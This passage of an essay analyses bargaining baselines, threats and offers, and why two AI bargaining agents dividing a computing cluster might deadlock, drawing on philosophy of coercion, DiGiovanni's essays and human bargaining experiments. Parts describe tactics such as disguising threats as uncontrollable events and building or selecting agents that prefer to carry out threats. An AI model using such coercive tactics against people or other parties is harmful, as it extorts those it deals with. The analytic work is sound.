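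Blackmail is the hardest case for the moral baseline, because the blackmailer may be free to do what he threatens. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) discusses how a man named Allen blackmailed Oscar Wilde over his sexual behaviour. If Allen was free to tell what he knew, his silence was more than he owed Wilde, so by that baseline his proposal to sell it was an offer. Sex between men was then a crime in Britain, so someone might argue that Allen had a duty to report it, which would put his silence still further above the baseline.

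Some moralised accounts deal with this by adding that a proposal is also illegitimate if it ties a permissible act to an improper demand. The philosopher James Shaw instead argues that the blackmailer does wrong by trying to take over a decision that belongs to the target, whether or not the target has any right to secrecy. Both answers seem right about Allen, but they rest on how the blackmailer uses his power, not on a comparison of Wilde's prospects with a baseline.

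The moral baseline mostly reproduces the disagreement between A and B. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) notes that defenders of a moral account disagree over whether prior rights alone should set the baseline or whether the general good should count too. The general good can't help the agents choose among efficient divisions in the cluster, because all of them have the same total. The agents also disagree about rights, where A can appeal to the plans its firm built around 70 units and B to the equal standing of the two firms.

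Wertheimer was more flexible than this may suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. A court has to decide whether a contract binds, while a bargainer deciding whether to hold out needs to know whether refusing will discourage the demand.

### What the other side would do if it could not influence the target

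The fifth baseline, designed for that purpose, is the outcome the target would get if the other side believed that nothing it said or did could change the target's behaviour. Yudkowsky's and Elhauge's tests both rely on a version of it. The best argument for it is that a reputation for refusing should prevent any demand that would leave the target worse off than this baseline. It also has the advantage of classifying a blackmailer's demand as a threat when he would gain nothing from publishing, even if he has every right to publish.

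This baseline can be a perverse guide to who has wronged whom. Suppose one stranger at the pond is kind enough that he would have dived in anyway if he had thought the father could not be persuaded to pay, while another would have walked on. The kind stranger's request for 1,000 dollars counts as a threat and the callous stranger's as an honest trade, so the callous stranger comes out better. The father still needs to know which stranger he faces, because his daughter will live if he refuses the kind one and drown if he refuses the callous one. The slave owner also comes out better than he deserves. He beats the slave for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour, so he would go on doing it if he thought the slave could not be influenced, and his proposal therefore counts as an offer.

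The definition also doesn't specify what a party that cannot be influenced would do, and the baseline depends on this. B gets 20 units by blocking, so it is better off accepting any fixed demand from A that leaves it more than 20. A's baseline could therefore be 50, 70 or 79 units, depending on which demand A is assumed to make. The obvious repair is to assume that A does whatever it would have done if B had never approached it, but that needs a status quo or an expected course of events.

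The five baselines divide three of these cases as follows, assuming that the stranger has a duty to rescue the child and that the shop has no duty to keep its old price:

| Baseline | Owner will skip a beating if the slave does a task | Stranger will save the child for 1,000 dollars | Shop sharply raises the price of bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Offer | Offer | Threat |
| Expected course | Offer | Threat where passers-by usually help; otherwise offer | Threat |
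| No interaction | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| What the other side owes | Threat | Threat | Offer |
| Other side cannot influence the target | Offer | Threat if he would have helped anyway; otherwise offer | Depends on what the customer would do regardless |

Only the moral baseline matches what most people would probably say about all three cases. It is also the hardest baseline for two agents to settle by checking records or making predictions.

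### How to move a baseline

Most of these baselines depend on facts that a bargainer can misreport or change. The simplest trick is to present a threat as something outside one's control. A government's negotiator might say he personally likes the terms but needs something to satisfy his population. He might also say he isn't sure he can restrain the army once it arrives, or that his president is crazy and needs a concession to calm him down. In each case he describes the harm as something that will happen anyway, rather than something he will do if the other side refuses, so he appears to be offering to help prevent it.

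B could do this in the cluster by telling A that the engineers at B's firm have already programmed the blockade, and that 50 units might persuade them to call it off. If A believes this, its expected outcome drops from 70 units to 20, and B becomes a mediator instead of a threatener.

Nozick distinguished such threats from real warnings by looking at the speaker's reasons. The handout *Coercion* describes four employers, each of whom announces that the company will close if the workers vote for a union. One would rather stay open but commits to closing to deter the vote. Another doesn't care whether the company stays open and makes the announcement to deter the vote. Both of these employers are threatening the workers. A third would prefer to close and makes the announcement only to inform the workers, which is a warning.

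The employer in the disputed case would also prefer to close, but he announces this to influence the vote. Nozick's approach suggests that the announcement is a warning, because the employer did not choose the closure itself to make a union less attractive. According to the handout, critics may find this distinction unstable. If B is an AI agent, inspecting its code might show that B cannot stop the blockade, but would be much less likely to show why B's firm built B that way.

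A bargainer can also worsen the target's position before making an offer. Kiener reports Zimmerman's example of someone who offers a person a badly paid job while preventing him from looking for work elsewhere, an offer Zimmerman counts as coercive. B's firm could do something similar by booking up every other computing provider in December and offering A 50 units in January. To detect this, A has to set its baseline at a date before the interference, and the two agents may not agree on that date.

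For agents that people design, the most troubling method is to build an agent that wants to carry out its threats, which defeats the fifth baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar but more ordinary case. Smith watches television, Jones disapproves, and Smith offers to change his habits if Jones pays him. This is coercive under at least one account of coercion, but under the fifth baseline it is a trade, since Smith was going to watch anyway. If Jones is known to pay, though, Smith has a reason to acquire more habits that Jones can't stand.

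The cluster example shows how strong such a preference must be. Suppose B's training makes a blockade worth a bonus of some extra units to it. If A would never accept less than 70, B gets 30 by giving in or 20 plus the bonus by blocking, so it blocks if the bonus is above 10. If the bonus is below 30, B still prefers an equal split to a blockade. With a bonus of 15, B would sincerely block A's jobs even if it thought A would never give way. A's baseline then falls to 20, and the demand for 50 becomes an offer that leaves A 30 units better off.

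A can respond by applying Elhauge's test one step earlier, to the firm that built B instead of to B itself, as one would with a bargainer who signs a penalty contract. In a blockade, the firm actually gets only 20 units when it could have had 30, so it would not have built B this way if it had believed that A would never give in. A can therefore return to the baseline that would have applied without the preference.

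That answer is harder to use when nobody chose the preference. A photographer who follows an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures is a blackmailer. If they walked into a picture he was taking of something else, he can say he is charging them for the service of suppressing it. But suppose photographers work wherever they like, and only those who happen to work where lovers meet can make a living. The trade will end up full of photographers who catch couples, even though none of them set out to.

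A firm could get the same result by training many versions of a bargaining agent and keeping those that obtain the most computing resources. If other agents give up resources to avoid blockades, versions that prefer blocking will do well, even if the firm never wanted such an agent. A would have to ask whether that preference would have spread if no agent had ever made such concessions. To find out, A would need the history of B's training and of the agents B met there, not just a copy of B's code.

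### Is any known default good enough?

Armstrong concluded from the trouble with defaults that picking some default matters more than picking exactly the right one, because people who know the default can adjust their expectations and behaviour to it.

The cluster case gives this some support. Suppose a technician with no opinion about fairness announces that the default is 60/40. If both agents adopt it and drop their original demands, they avoid the blockade. Any other default between 50/50 and 70/30 would do the same. The choice among these defaults moves at most 20 units from one firm to the other, whereas the two firms lose 60 units if they have no common default.

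But the default has to be an efficient division that both sides prefer to a breakdown. B would be better off in the blockade than with a default of 85/15, and if the blockade itself were the default, the agents would still have 60 units to divide and no rule for dividing them.

The agents also have to adopt the default, because A and B might know each other's baselines and still each hold out for its own. Choosing the default can therefore be as hard as choosing the shares, unless someone else chooses it or the agents agree on it before they know which default would favour them.

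A default that follows events can also give both sides a reason to fight. Suppose this year's shares automatically become next year's default. In a year-long blockade, B loses 10 units compared with accepting 30. If the blockade forces A down to an equal split from then on, B gains 20 units a year and recovers its loss in six months. A loses 30 units compared with accepting 50, but keeping its old share is worth 20 units a year, so it recovers its loss in eighteen months. If each expects the other to give way after a year, both have reason to fight now over a default that will last. Fixing the shares at 60/40 for ten years, whatever either side did in the meantime, would remove that incentive. So would letting the default change only in ways that threats cannot affect. Some bargaining solutions at least limit how much a threat can win.

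Armstrong's claim is therefore most convincing when the differences between the candidate defaults are small compared with the harm of having no default, as they are in the cluster. It is much less convincing when someone finds one of the defaults intolerable, as Nozick's slave does even though he knows exactly what to expect each morning and has had every chance to adjust to it.

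## From two baselines to mutual refusal, premise by premise

Whether A and B would really end up in the blockade depends on three premises:

1. Agents built separately may hold baselines that together claim more than there is.
2. Each agent refuses any demand that it classes as extortion.
3. Neither agent gives ground when it learns the other's baseline.

If the baselines clash and the other two premises hold, at least one agent will refuse any given division, and both get 20 units. The reasoning is valid, so any weakness must lie in the premises, and each premise faces a serious objection. DiGiovanni has answered most of these objections in informal essays that rely on thought experiments rather than data.

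### When two baselines clash

Baselines in the cluster are incompatible when their shares add up to more than 100 units. A's 70 and B's 50 add up to 120, which is 20 too many.

Different baselines can be compatible. Suppose A still judged proposals by last year's shares, which gave it 70 units, but B judged them by what its firm needs to finish its scheduled jobs, which came to 25. The baselines would add up to 95 units, so any division that gave A between 70 and 75 would satisfy both agents. They might argue about who should have the spare capacity, but neither would have a reason to call the other an extortioner.

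An overlap doesn't guarantee failure either. If each agent will accept a little less than its baseline, they can make a deal whenever the two concessions add up to at least 20 units, even if they disagree about fairness. For example, A might go down to 58 and B to 42. But if both agents strictly refuse to go below their baselines, an overlap of one unit prevents a deal just as an overlap of 20 does. It is hard to believe that anyone would want an agent to refuse a deal over one unit.

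The firefighters' strike, in which the union and the city each accuse the other of endangering the public, can show the same pattern. Suppose the union compares the city's offer with wages in neighbouring cities, while the city compares the union's demand with the expiring contract. If the neighbouring cities pay more than the contract, no wage satisfies both baselines. Each side then believes the other is using blackmail to get something it has no right to.

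But mutual accusations can also arise when both sides share a baseline. Suppose the union and the city accept the same default, in which the crews keep working and the talks continue. A hard line by either side leaves the other worse off than that default, so if both take a hard line, both accusations are correct. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers steer straight at each other, each wants the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither does. Similarly, a default of 60/40 in the cluster made both demands extortion. To find out whether two sides have different baselines, one would have to ask each what it would have considered a normal outcome.

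### Birkeland's model of principled disagreement

The social theorist Jon Elster argued in 1989 that a clash of norms is harder to settle than a clash of interests, because people argue about norms in terms of their honour. He said they can still compromise if one or both soften their position and put self-interest first. Birkeland (2011), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, modelled this idea mathematically, and Birkeland and Tungodden generalised the model in a later paper of the same name.

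Two people divide a sum of money, which counts as 1. Each has a share *s* that he considers fair for himself, and a weight β that measures how much he cares about fairness compared with money. If he receives a share *x*, his utility is

*x* − β(*x* − *s*)²

The first term is the money, and the second is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from his fair share. If there is no deal, his utility is zero. He therefore rejects any share for which the penalty is greater than the money. The smallest share he will accept is

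(1 + 2β*s* − √(1 + 4β*s*)) / 2β

When β is close to zero, the smallest share he will accept is also close to zero. As β grows, this minimum rises towards his fair share, *s*, so someone who cares only about fairness will accept nothing less than *s*.

If the two fair shares add up to 1, a deal is always possible, because both people prefer the fair division to no deal. If they add up to more than 1, no deal is possible once both weights are high enough. Birkeland assumes that each person knows the other's preferences, so the breakdown can happen without bluffing or ignorance.

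Birkeland and Tungodden give the example of two executives who have to share a bonus. One's business depends on the price of oil and the other's on the price of aluminium. Suppose the oil executive produced four times as much, but aluminium sold at twelve times the price, so the aluminium executive brought in three quarters of the revenue. The oil executive thinks prices are a matter of luck and claims four fifths of the bonus, in proportion to output. The aluminium executive claims three quarters, in proportion to revenue. If both have a weight of 8, the oil executive will accept no less than 0.54 of the bonus and the aluminium executive no less than 0.50. These shares add up to 1.04, which is more than the whole bonus, so the executives cannot make a deal.

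Birkeland and Tungodden consider a weight of 8 realistic because estimates from two earlier experiments correspond to average weights of 6.0 and 7.7. However, their example only narrowly rules out a deal. If both weights are 7.7, the smallest acceptable shares still add up to about 1.03, but if both are 6.0, they add up to 0.98 and a deal is just possible. The executives' claims also overlap by a large amount, 55% of the bonus.

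In the cluster, the overlap is only 20%, and two people with ordinary weights would still reach a deal. Suppose each side values the blockade at the 20 units it would get. With a weight of 8, A would accept anything above about 51 units and B anything above about 36, which leaves many possible deals. Both weights would have to be nearly 30 before no deal was possible. A and B fail because they refuse extortion no matter how much they lose by refusing, as if their weights were infinite. On these estimates, a blockade would require agents much more rigid than the average person in an experiment.

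The result also depends on applying the penalty for unfairness to deals but not to breakdowns, an assumption that Birkeland and Tungodden call "certainly not uncontroversial". If the penalty applied to both, A would find 20 units in a blockade much worse than 50 in a deal, and would take the 50. A strong desire for a fair share is therefore not enough to cause a breakdown. The agent must also consider it worse to agree to a shortfall than to suffer a larger one without agreeing. A policy of refusing extortion has this feature because it is meant to deny the other side a reward.

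Executives who would rather have no bonus than an unfair one get what they prefer when the talks break down. But A and B bargain for firms that want computing. If A's designers gave it an aversion to unfair deals that its firm doesn't share, the firm loses 30 units it would have accepted.

A firm might still want a principled agent. Birkeland and Tungodden show that as long as a deal is possible and follows Nash's rule, a bargainer who is getting less than he considers fair gets more if he cares more about fairness or raises his idea of a fair share. Each firm therefore has a reason to make its agent more stubborn, up to the point where no deal is possible. But that point depends on how stubborn the other firm has made its agent.

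### Would capable agents come to share a baseline?

Good reasoners agree about arithmetic, and perhaps sufficiently capable agents would also agree on how to divide a cluster, or at least reach their decisions in the same way. If so, the first premise would fail for the agents that matter most.

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) accepts that capable agents will converge on the most effective methods for many kinds of problem. He argues that bargaining is different because the problem is posed by other agents, so a method's effectiveness depends on which agents it is used against. Suppose A trained with partners that usually gave way to appeals to precedent, while B trained with partners that usually gave way to appeals to equality. Each agent learns to rely on the principle that worked in training, and neither has made a mistake.

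Agents may also face high-stakes bargaining long before they are ideal reasoners. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay asked why people could not leave such problems to future AI systems, which should be better at solving them. DiGiovanni replied that an agent can be good at solving problems alone, or with partners who share its goals, without being good at this kind of bargaining. The people who build early systems might also lock them into bad commitments before the systems can think the matter through.

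Agents might still converge because fair demands are safer. More partners will accept a demand that treats both sides alike than a greedy one. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be the exception for this reason, and he notes that evolution tends to favour symmetrical ideas of fairness. This is a good reason to expect few agents to demand 79 units, but it does less to settle a dispute between two respectable principles. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both treat the two sides symmetrically, yet they give different answers when B cannot use more than 50 units. A can also argue that letting everyone keep last year's share is a form of impartiality.

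Two agents built from the same model and trained the same way might well arrive at the same baseline. But their owners can still give them different instructions, and A's firm has an obvious reason to tell its agent about last year. The first premise is only that separately built agents *may* hold clashing baselines, which is easy to accept, though how often they will is an open question.

### Does refusing pay?

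To explain properly why an agent would turn down 50 units when it will otherwise get 20, we would need to set out its options, say how it expects the other side to respond to each and why, and show which option it expects to turn out best. A common answer is that the agent doesn't want to be exploited, but DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) that this is a heuristic and doesn't explain the choice. He says the same of claims that an agent wants to punish unfair demands, or that it "reasons as if" it moves first.

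The cluster can be used to try this. Suppose each agent must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold to its demand or be ready to give way. If both are ready to give way, assume they settle on 60/40. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B holds to 50 | B is ready to give way |
|---|---|---|
| A holds to 70 | (20, 20) | (70, 30) |
| A is ready to give way | (50, 50) | (60, 40) |

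Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold. A can expect 70 − 50*p* units if it holds and 60 − 10*p* if it is ready to give way, so holding is better only if *p* is below 1/4. By the same method, B should hold only if it thinks the probability that A will hold is below 1/2.

Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B will hold, and B thinks there is a 40% chance that A will. A expects 60 units from holding and 58 from being ready to give way. B expects 38 and 36 from the same options. Both hold because, by its own estimate, each gains two units by doing so. The result is the blockade, in which each gets 20 units.

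Economists would say that each choice was optimal *ex ante*, given what the agent knew when it chose, even though both agents could have done better *ex post*, judged with the result known. DiGiovanni uses this distinction against the argument that intelligent agents will avoid conflict because it is wasteful. Conflict is wasteful in the sense that some deal would have been better for both agents, but each may still have chosen well given its uncertainty.

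This calculation only weakly supports the second premise. Holding makes sense only if A is more than 75% confident that B will give way. If A thinks B is equally likely to hold or give way, it can expect 45 units from holding and 55 from being ready to give way.

Reputation can change whether A should hold. Suppose a record of holding out is worth another 10 units to A in later dealings with other agents. A should then hold as long as *p* is below 1/2. If the record is worth more than 30 units, A should hold whatever it believes about B. So an agent that bargains often, with partners who can see its record, has a much stronger reason to refuse than an agent that bargains once.

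An agent may also refuse without any calculation, because it learned a rule in training. DiGiovanni accepts that if people and current AI systems find a crude rule intuitive, this may be evidence that future AI systems will too, though he finds it hard to say how strong that evidence is. He asks only that writers separate this prediction from claims about what rational agents have reason to do. The second premise can be true as either kind of claim. Developers could train agents not to follow a learned rule of refusal without making them worse bargainers, but if refusing is in an agent's interest, removing the policy would put that agent at a disadvantage.

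### Would good forecasters both be wrong?

In the example above, A and B both underestimated how likely the other was to hold. One objection is that capable agents would forecast each other better. Game theorists usually assume that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies. In two of the equilibria in the table, one agent holds and the other gives way, so there is no blockade. In a third, A holds half the time and B a quarter of the time, so a blockade occurs one time in eight.

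DiGiovanni doubts that AI bargainers will be in equilibrium. Agents might reach equilibrium by learning from each other's past behaviour, and economists have proved theorems to this effect. But B's past choices reflected what B believed about its partners at the time, and B has probably revised those beliefs since. The stakes may also have been much lower, so it isn't clear how A should extrapolate from B's record to a dispute over an entire cluster.

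Another argument is that rational agents think alike, so A can predict B by asking what A would do in B's place. DiGiovanni finds it more realistic that rational agents fall into several clusters, whose members can predict one another but not outsiders. He responds to the claim that real behaviour fits the equilibrium model by arguing that people routinely depart from it, even in games far simpler than bargaining with conditional commitments.

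He recommends treating each agent as making a decision under uncertainty. He quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that other agents' acts, like natural disasters, are "just facts about an uncertain world".

These replies show that two competent agents can both be wrong about each other, but not that this will happen often. A and B will both refuse only if each is overconfident that the other will give way. Merely vague forecasts would lead A to compromise.

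### Why not look first?

If forecasting the other's commitments is hard, each agent could check them instead. A blockade destroys 60 units, so it seems obvious that each should check before it commits itself. An agent that learned of a clash would adjust, and the third premise would then fail.

DiGiovanni considers two agents that each choose a program, meaning a procedure that determines the agent's demands and can respond to the other agent's program. He assumes that their commitments are fully credible and that they can overcome any private information problems. He then examines three ways they might try to ensure that their demands are compatible.

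One way for B to avoid an incompatible demand is to look at A's program before choosing its own, perhaps on a server that both trust. But A's program may demand more from an agent that has looked, because that agent probably looked in order to adapt, and an agent that adapts will probably concede.

In the cluster, B could look first and accept whatever A has left it, or it could commit blindly to 50. If A gives way to a blind commitment with probability *r*, B can expect 20 + 30*r* units from making one. If A demands 70 from an agent that has looked, B gets 30 by looking, and committing blindly is better only if *r* is above 1/3. If A demands 79 instead, B gets only 21 by looking, and committing blindly is better if *r* is above 1/30. So when B expects a harder demand, a blind commitment can be attractive even if it will probably fail.

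A would be better off if B trusted it not to do this. But B reads A's program only after B has looked, and by then A loses no trust by making a harder demand. DiGiovanni adds that the program doesn't need to respond to looking, because A could watch for B to consult the server and then lock in a high demand.

This problem disappears if B can look without A finding out. It may come back if A's program can examine how B reached its decision, not just whether B used the server. So the argument against looking first applies mainly to agents that can observe a lot about each other.

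B could instead commit blindly to a program that adjusts by itself. It might demand 50, check whether that is compatible with A's demand, and ask for less if it is not. This has the same weakness. If A can make its demand depend on B's program, it has every reason to demand more from a program that retreats. If B's program will accept anything better than the blockade, A can ask for 79 units and get them. (A program that keeps its demand and changes only what happens after a clash need not have this weakness, and some safe Pareto improvements work this way.)

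The remaining possibility is for the agents to rely on their similarity. Two copies of the same program with the same information will make the same choice. Each can therefore reason that if it makes a moderate demand, the other will too, even though they never communicate. Decision theories that consider such links are called acausal, because neither choice causes the other.

DiGiovanni answers that agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure. They may have different information, notice different evidence, model the problem differently, or use different shortcuts where an exact calculation is impossible. An agent that can break the link between its decision and the other's has a reason to do so if it is confident enough that the other will concede.

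A and B might fail to agree even if they follow the same procedure, because they are in different positions. For example, the rule "insist on the most respectable principle that favours your own firm" leads A to demand 70 and B to demand 50. If both realised this, they would have a reason to drop the rule, but they would have to replace it with one that picks the same division for both.

A reader of the 2023 essay suggested that an agent might moderate its demands because it had seen from the other agent's code that the other would refuse anything excessive. DiGiovanni replied that, by the same reasoning, a fair agent should lower its demand when it meets a greedy agent that is firmly committed to a high one.

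The same essay considers agents that follow an updateless policy. Such an agent acts on the commitment it would have wanted to make before it received information that weakens its bargaining position. DiGiovanni accepts that in the right form this could prevent careless commitments. If A had insisted on last year's shares only because it never thought of an equal split, it could now consider one. But if both agents deliberately disregard each other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken. The third premise is therefore weak when an agent has simply overlooked the other's baseline, and stronger when it deliberately disregards a baseline it knows about.

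A baseline is also different from a commitment. B might learn that A sincerely believes in last year's shares without learning whether A will hold out for them. A's sincerity might still be a reason for B to yield. B refuses extortion to make threats unprofitable, and if A will hold out whatever B does, refusing A deters nothing and B loses 10 units. But if B always yields to sincere opponents, other firms will want to build agents that sincerely believe in whatever baseline suits the firm. B would need to yield in a way that leaves such firms with nothing to gain. Graded refusal aims to do this, though DiGiovanni objects that it is a complete solution only if nearly everyone adopts it or the other side chooses its policy in response.

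In 2023 he expected that smart agents would probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and he doesn't claim that failure is inevitable. His arguments show that each obvious way of avoiding a clash can put the agent that uses it at a disadvantage. Some agents will accept that disadvantage. In the cluster case, B should be willing to accept it if looking first would still get it 30 units and A seems unlikely to give way.

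### Other reasons why the same talks might fail

A and B could end up in the blockade even without disagreeing about baselines, for example because of private information. Suppose that, unknown to B, A has a contract with another provider and would have 55 units in a blockade instead of 20. B demands 50, and A refuses because it does better without a deal. Any division that gave A between 55 and 80 units would be better for both, but B has no way of knowing that its demand is too high.

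A could tell B about the contract, but it would have a reason to make the same claim if there were no contract. DiGiovanni describes a similar difficulty in war. Two sides could avoid fighting by dividing the prize according to each side's chance of winning, but each may suspect the other of exaggerating its strength. This difficulty goes away if the facts can be verified, whereas a clash of baselines can remain even when both sides know everything.

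Timing is another possible cause. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems both lock in a demand for 60% because of a delay in verifying each other's commitments. In the cluster, these demands would total 120 units, the same as A's and B's baselines combined. Yet both systems might believe that an equal split is fair, and each may have been trying to commit first to gain an extra 10 units.

Without the delay, whichever system moved second would see the other's commitment and could settle for 40 units, twice what it would get in the blockade. Another possible remedy is to make the commitment revocable, so that a system drops its demand for 60% if the other has already committed to an incompatible one. DiGiovanni doubts this would be enough, because a system known to back down invites high demands, as B's adjusting program did.

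An agent may even prolong the delay on purpose. In DiGiovanni's general model of bargaining, an agent can block itself from learning about the other's commitments. An agent that cannot yet make the commitment it wants might do this so that the other has nothing to gain by committing early. But both agents may do it, and each would then commit without knowing what the other has done.

The three causes call for different remedies:

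| Cause of the blockade | Reveal private facts | See commitments in time | Agree on a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible baselines and strict refusal | Does not help | Helps only if one agent will yield | Helps |
| Private information | Helps | Does not help | Does not help |
| Both lock in 60% before seeing the other's demand | Does not help | Helps | Not enough by itself |

The causes can also combine. A may lock in a number taken from its baseline, a delay may prevent it from reconsidering, and the risk may look acceptable because A is unsure how firm B is. To isolate the effect of the baselines, one would have to give both agents all the facts, let each see the other's commitments without delay, and run the talks again. If the talks still ended in the blockade, neither private information nor timing could be the reason.

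## Experiments on people who bargain from different baselines

Since the late 1970s, economists have run experiments in which two people bargain over how to divide something. They design the experiments so that more than one division can look fair. Most pairs still reach a deal, so the useful evidence is about what makes failure more common.

### Equal chances or equal money

Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf needed to know how much each player valued each possible deal to test Nash's theory of bargaining, so in 1979 they had people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each player had a cash prize of their own, and each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning that prize. Players who ran out of time without a deal got nothing.

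The advantage of this design, as Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, is that attitudes to risk make no difference, because each player either wins the prize or gets nothing. The percentage of tickets a player holds can therefore serve as the payoff. Nash's rule then gives each player 50 tickets, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

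Suppose two players divide 100 lottery tickets, and one can win $20 while the other can win $5. With 50 tickets each, they can expect $10 and $2.50 on average. If the $20 player takes 20 tickets and the $5 player takes 80, each can expect $4. Equal chances and equal expected money are both simple standards, but the $20 player does better under the first and the $5 player under the second. In Roth and Malouf's experiment, players who knew only their own prize agreed on splits very close to 50/50. When both players knew both prizes and the prizes were unequal, some agreements clustered around equal chances and others around equal expected money.

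Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then tried to find out whose knowledge mattered. One player always had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. The experimenters varied who knew both prizes, and also whether the players knew what the other had been told. The players sat at separate terminals and could send each other messages about anything except who they were. Equal money became a common agreement only when the $5 player knew both prizes. Roth's lecture slides, *Nash Bargaining*, list the percentage of pairs that failed to agree:

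| Who knew both prizes | Each player knew what the other had been told | Players were unsure what the other had been told |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

In the column for players who knew what the other had been told, a second baseline changed the terms of the deals but hardly changed how many pairs made one. This fits poorly with the argument about A and B. In the two conditions where the $5 player didn't know both prizes, equal chances was the only baseline, and 14% and 20% of pairs failed to agree. In the two where the $5 player did know both, two baselines competed, and 19% and 17% failed.

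A second standard caused many more failures when players were unsure what the other had been told. Failure rates rose from 8% and 17% to 33% and 26%, and Roth reports that the last two were significantly higher than the others. In the worst case, the $5 player knew both prizes but was unaware that the $20 player did not. A $5 player who asked for 80 tickets because of the smaller prize might meet a $20 player who honestly doubted that the prize was so small. The $5 player could not tell whether that doubt was sincere or a bargaining trick.

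That is close to the mutual suspicion in the cluster, but much of it came from private information. In the argument about A and B, the two may fail to agree even if they fully know each other's baselines, whereas people in that position mostly did agree.

The $5 players also gained nothing overall by insisting on equal money when they were unsure what the other player knew. Those who knew both prizes got more tickets when they made a deal than those who didn't, but they made fewer deals, and the two effects cancelled out. The extra failures left the $20 players worse off.

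Some principles that favour one side never become serious standards. In 1981 Roth, Malouf and Murnighan expressed the prizes in chips and told some players how many chips the other player could win, but not what those chips were worth in money. A player with the smaller chip prize could have asked for more tickets, as players with smaller cash prizes had done. The two situations were strategically equivalent, but the players with chips settled near 50/50. Roth's explanation is that people will bargain over a standard only if it has some shared social credibility. "Last year's shares" and "equal shares" both have that credibility among people, which is partly why the clash between A and B is plausible.

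### Training people to expect a particular split

If baselines come partly from experience, an experimenter should be able to create them. Roth and Schoumaker did this in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1982) with 30 students, half of whom could win $40 and half $10. Equal expected winnings again required giving 20 lottery tickets to the player with the larger prize and 80 to the other.

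Each student played 25 games. In each game, both players stated a demand. If the demands added up to more than 100 tickets, each player then chose whether to repeat the demand or accept the other's offer. Two groups of ten students played their first 15 games against a computer, although the instructions led them to believe they were facing other people. The computer trained one group to expect a 20/80 split and the other to expect 50/50. A third group had no such training. For the last ten games, students in all three groups played members of their own group and could see how their opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15.

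The effect of the training showed no sign of fading over those ten games. When they made a deal, the $40 players got an average of 27% of the tickets in the group trained on 20/80, 50% in the group trained on 50/50, and 43% in the untrained group. Each trained group failed to agree in 9 of its 50 games, compared with 15 of 50 in the untrained group. That difference is too small to be statistically significant with this sample size, but it fits Armstrong's suggestion that having a known default matters more than having the right one.

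Roth and Schoumaker also show why such expectations sustain themselves. A player who cares only about winning should repeat a demand if the chance that the other will do the same is below

(the sum of the two demands − 100) / the player's own demand

Suppose a $10 player demands 80 tickets and a $40 player demands 50, so their demands exceed the supply by 30. The $10 player should insist if the chance that the other player will insist is below 30/80, or 37.5%. For the $40 player, the threshold is 30/50, or 60%. A $10 player who is used to getting 80 tickets expects the other to yield and so insists, while a $40 player who is used to yielding expects the other to insist and so yields. Both predictions come true, which gives the next pair even more reason to make them.

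In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Ken Binmore and colleagues trained groups of people to use one of four bargaining solutions. The convention a group learned predicted what its members called fair, so a person's sense of fairness can depend on which opponents they met. This is close to DiGiovanni's point that a bargaining method can look good because of the partners it was tried on.

But Roth and Schoumaker never paired students from the two trained groups with each other. That pairing would have been the nearest human equivalent of A meeting B. A $10 player who had learned to expect 80 tickets would have faced a $40 player who had learned to expect 50. Because the experimenters had chosen both expectations, they could have attributed any extra failures to the mismatch.

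### Two readings of the same lawsuit

The competing standards are easy to see in the lottery games, but people in a lawsuit have to work out what would be fair from a mass of evidence, and they tend to reach conclusions that suit their own side. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993) studied this tendency in talks to settle a case before trial.

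In these experiments, one participant plays a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000, and another plays the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and both know that they have read the same pages. Before negotiating, each writes down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guesses what the judge awarded. The motorcyclists give higher figures than the drivers, and pairs with a wider gap between their figures settle less often.

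Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found the same pattern in simulated talks where failing to settle led to a strike that cost both sides money. The more biased the two sides' ideas of fairness were, the longer the strikes lasted. Neither correlation proves that the gap caused the trouble, because stubbornness might make a person both claim more and concede less.

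Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Some participants knew their role while they read the testimony, and others learned it only afterwards. Stubborn people should be about equally common in both groups, so any difference in how often pairs settled would have to come from when they learned their roles. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

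*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this work and concludes that the bias comes from weighing evidence selectively, that it causes impasse, and that correcting it makes impasse less common. The paper also reports finding the bias outside the laboratory, in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

This is the best evidence that different views of the same dispute can cause a breakdown. It is weaker evidence about baselines, because learning one's role early changes both what people think is fair and what they expect the judge to award, and the judge's award is the disagreement point. Suppose the motorcyclist expects the judge to award $60,000 and the driver expects $40,000. If going to court costs each of them less than $10,000, no settlement can satisfy both, even if neither cares about fairness. Better forecasts of the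 award would solve that problem, but they would not reconcile A's and B's baselines.

### Claims that can no longer all be met

In the experiment most like the cluster case, participants knew what they would lose if they failed to agree. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, studied 45 pairs of students in Vienna. Each pair played two department heads in a firm with a salary budget of 2,490 points. Whoever scored higher on a general knowledge quiz earned a claim to 1,660 points, and the other earned a claim to 830.

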